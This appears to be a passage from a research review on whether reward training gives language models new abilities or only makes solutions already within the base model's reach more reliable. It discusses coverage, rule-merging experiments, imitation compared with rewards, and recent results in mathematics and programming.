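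A model that makes many attempts at a maths problem may reach the right answer by guessing, so the researchers read the solutions. Of the 25 hardest school maths problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that training with rewards had made the models better at finding solutions already within the base model's reach. They also showed that the base model assigned high probability to its trained version's solutions, but this evidence is thin because it comes from only two problems.

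Training on a stronger model's written solutions extended what a small model could solve, however many attempts it was allowed. Cloning added abilities that training on rewards had not, although the stronger model had itself been trained on rewards. A student can even outperform its teacher if the teacher has extra information when correcting it. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, trained a small model to carry out household tasks in a text game. Cloning brought it to 65.7 percent, the same as GPT-4o. GPT-4o was then given the location of everything in the game and corrected the small model's attempts. Training on these corrections raised the small model to 91.8 percent.

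Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why a base model might contain so many solutions that it rarely produces. They define coverage by asking how often the data contain a response that the model makes at least N times less likely than the data do:

Cov_N = P( o(y | x) / p(y | x) ≥ N ),

where *o* is the distribution of responses in the data and *p* is the model's. A low value is good. When a program can pick out the best of N attempts, a low value is both necessary and sufficient for that method to work well.

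Models with similar log loss can differ greatly in coverage. One model might match its authors on 99.9 percent of texts and be 10,000 bits worse on each of the rest, while another is 10 bits worse on every text. Both have an average excess loss of about 10 bits per text. With N = 1,000, the first model covers all but one text in a thousand, while the second covers none because it makes every text 1,024 times less likely than the authors do.

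Assuming that some available model matches the data exactly, Chen and colleagues proved that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves the loss, and that coverage, unlike the loss, need not get worse as texts get longer. Their result also gives a version of the ceiling argument that avoids the objections to the simple one. If the authors never produce good responses to a task, a model trained on their text is unlikely to cover it. But if one author in ten does, the model can cover it too, and a checker can then pick out the good responses. Chen and colleagues are more cautious about reinforcement learning, saying only that researchers think it requires some form of coverage.

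### Building new skills from old ones

Training with rewards may not require a model that can already produce whole solutions. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a small artificial language in which they could check every step. They first trained a network to apply single rules that replace a group of letters with one letter, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens.

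On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time takes more tokens than that. The pretrained network solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, networks could solve such problems within 16 attempts by merging rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step, and no example in the first stage of training included that step. The merged rules became common only after thousands of rounds of training, and the networks then reused them on other problems.

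A second group of networks, trained to imitate their own successful attempts, improved faster at first and then stopped improving. A successful attempt may contain a faulty step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that step too. The reward method compared successes with failures on the same problem, so it discouraged steps that were common in failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar advantage for rewards when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits.

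This is clear evidence that training with rewards can produce solutions that sampling from the starting model would rarely find. Calling them "new" may overstate the result, though, because the token limit put the hardest problems out of reach, and a network that had learned every rule might have solved some of them with a higher limit.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to such building. Its experiments used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Models that had seen worked examples of two-part chains learned from rewards to solve chains of three to five parts. Models that could solve the separate parts but had never seen a chain did not improve. This conflicts with a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which a model learned from rewards to combine two functions that it had only practised separately.

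Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the starting model, because rewards affect different models differently. If the model already produces complete solutions sometimes, rewards make them more frequent. If it has all the separate skills but almost never combines them, rewards can teach the combination only when training happens to produce a complete solution. If it lacks some of the skills, it needs further examples first.

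The middle case explains how careful experiments can disagree. With 64 attempts at each problem, a solution with a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt will appear on about one problem in 1,600, and the other problems give the training nothing to reinforce. In Qu's tests on three small models, some versions performed every separate step reliably and still learned nothing from rewards. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to start the learning.

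The order of training may matter too. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues' finding that applying rewards directly to partly trained base models improved results both on the first attempt and at large k, whereas fine-tuning on examples before applying rewards led only to sharpening. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes the question as still actively debated, and lists unusually long reward training among the conditions under which researchers have reported real expansion.

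### Recent results in mathematics and programming

The strongest systems now do things that few or no people can. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that in 2026 frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about when polynomial functions can be reversed. They also cite OpenAI on a model that helped construct a case in which the equations of fluid flow break down after a finite time. The growth in METR's time horizons, which are based largely on software tasks, is similar evidence for programming.

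These results are strong evidence against the claim that a system which begins by imitating people must stay at their level. They are much weaker evidence about imitation alone, because the systems also trained on rewards, and help from people, programs that checked the output, and repeated attempts may have contributed to any particular result. The results also don't show that imitation contributed little, since the reward training started with models that had already learned from human text.

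Following Yue's method, researchers could compare such a system directly with its base model by giving the base model the same tools and a great many attempts. On long tasks, even that might not distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of existing ones. For example, if a proof needs 2,000 correct decisions in a row, a base model that makes each one correctly 99 percent of the time would complete the proof about once in 540 million attempts. If training with rewards raised its reliability to 99.9 percent per decision, it would succeed about once in seven attempts. Repeated sampling would appear to show a new ability, although the training had only made each step slightly more reliable.
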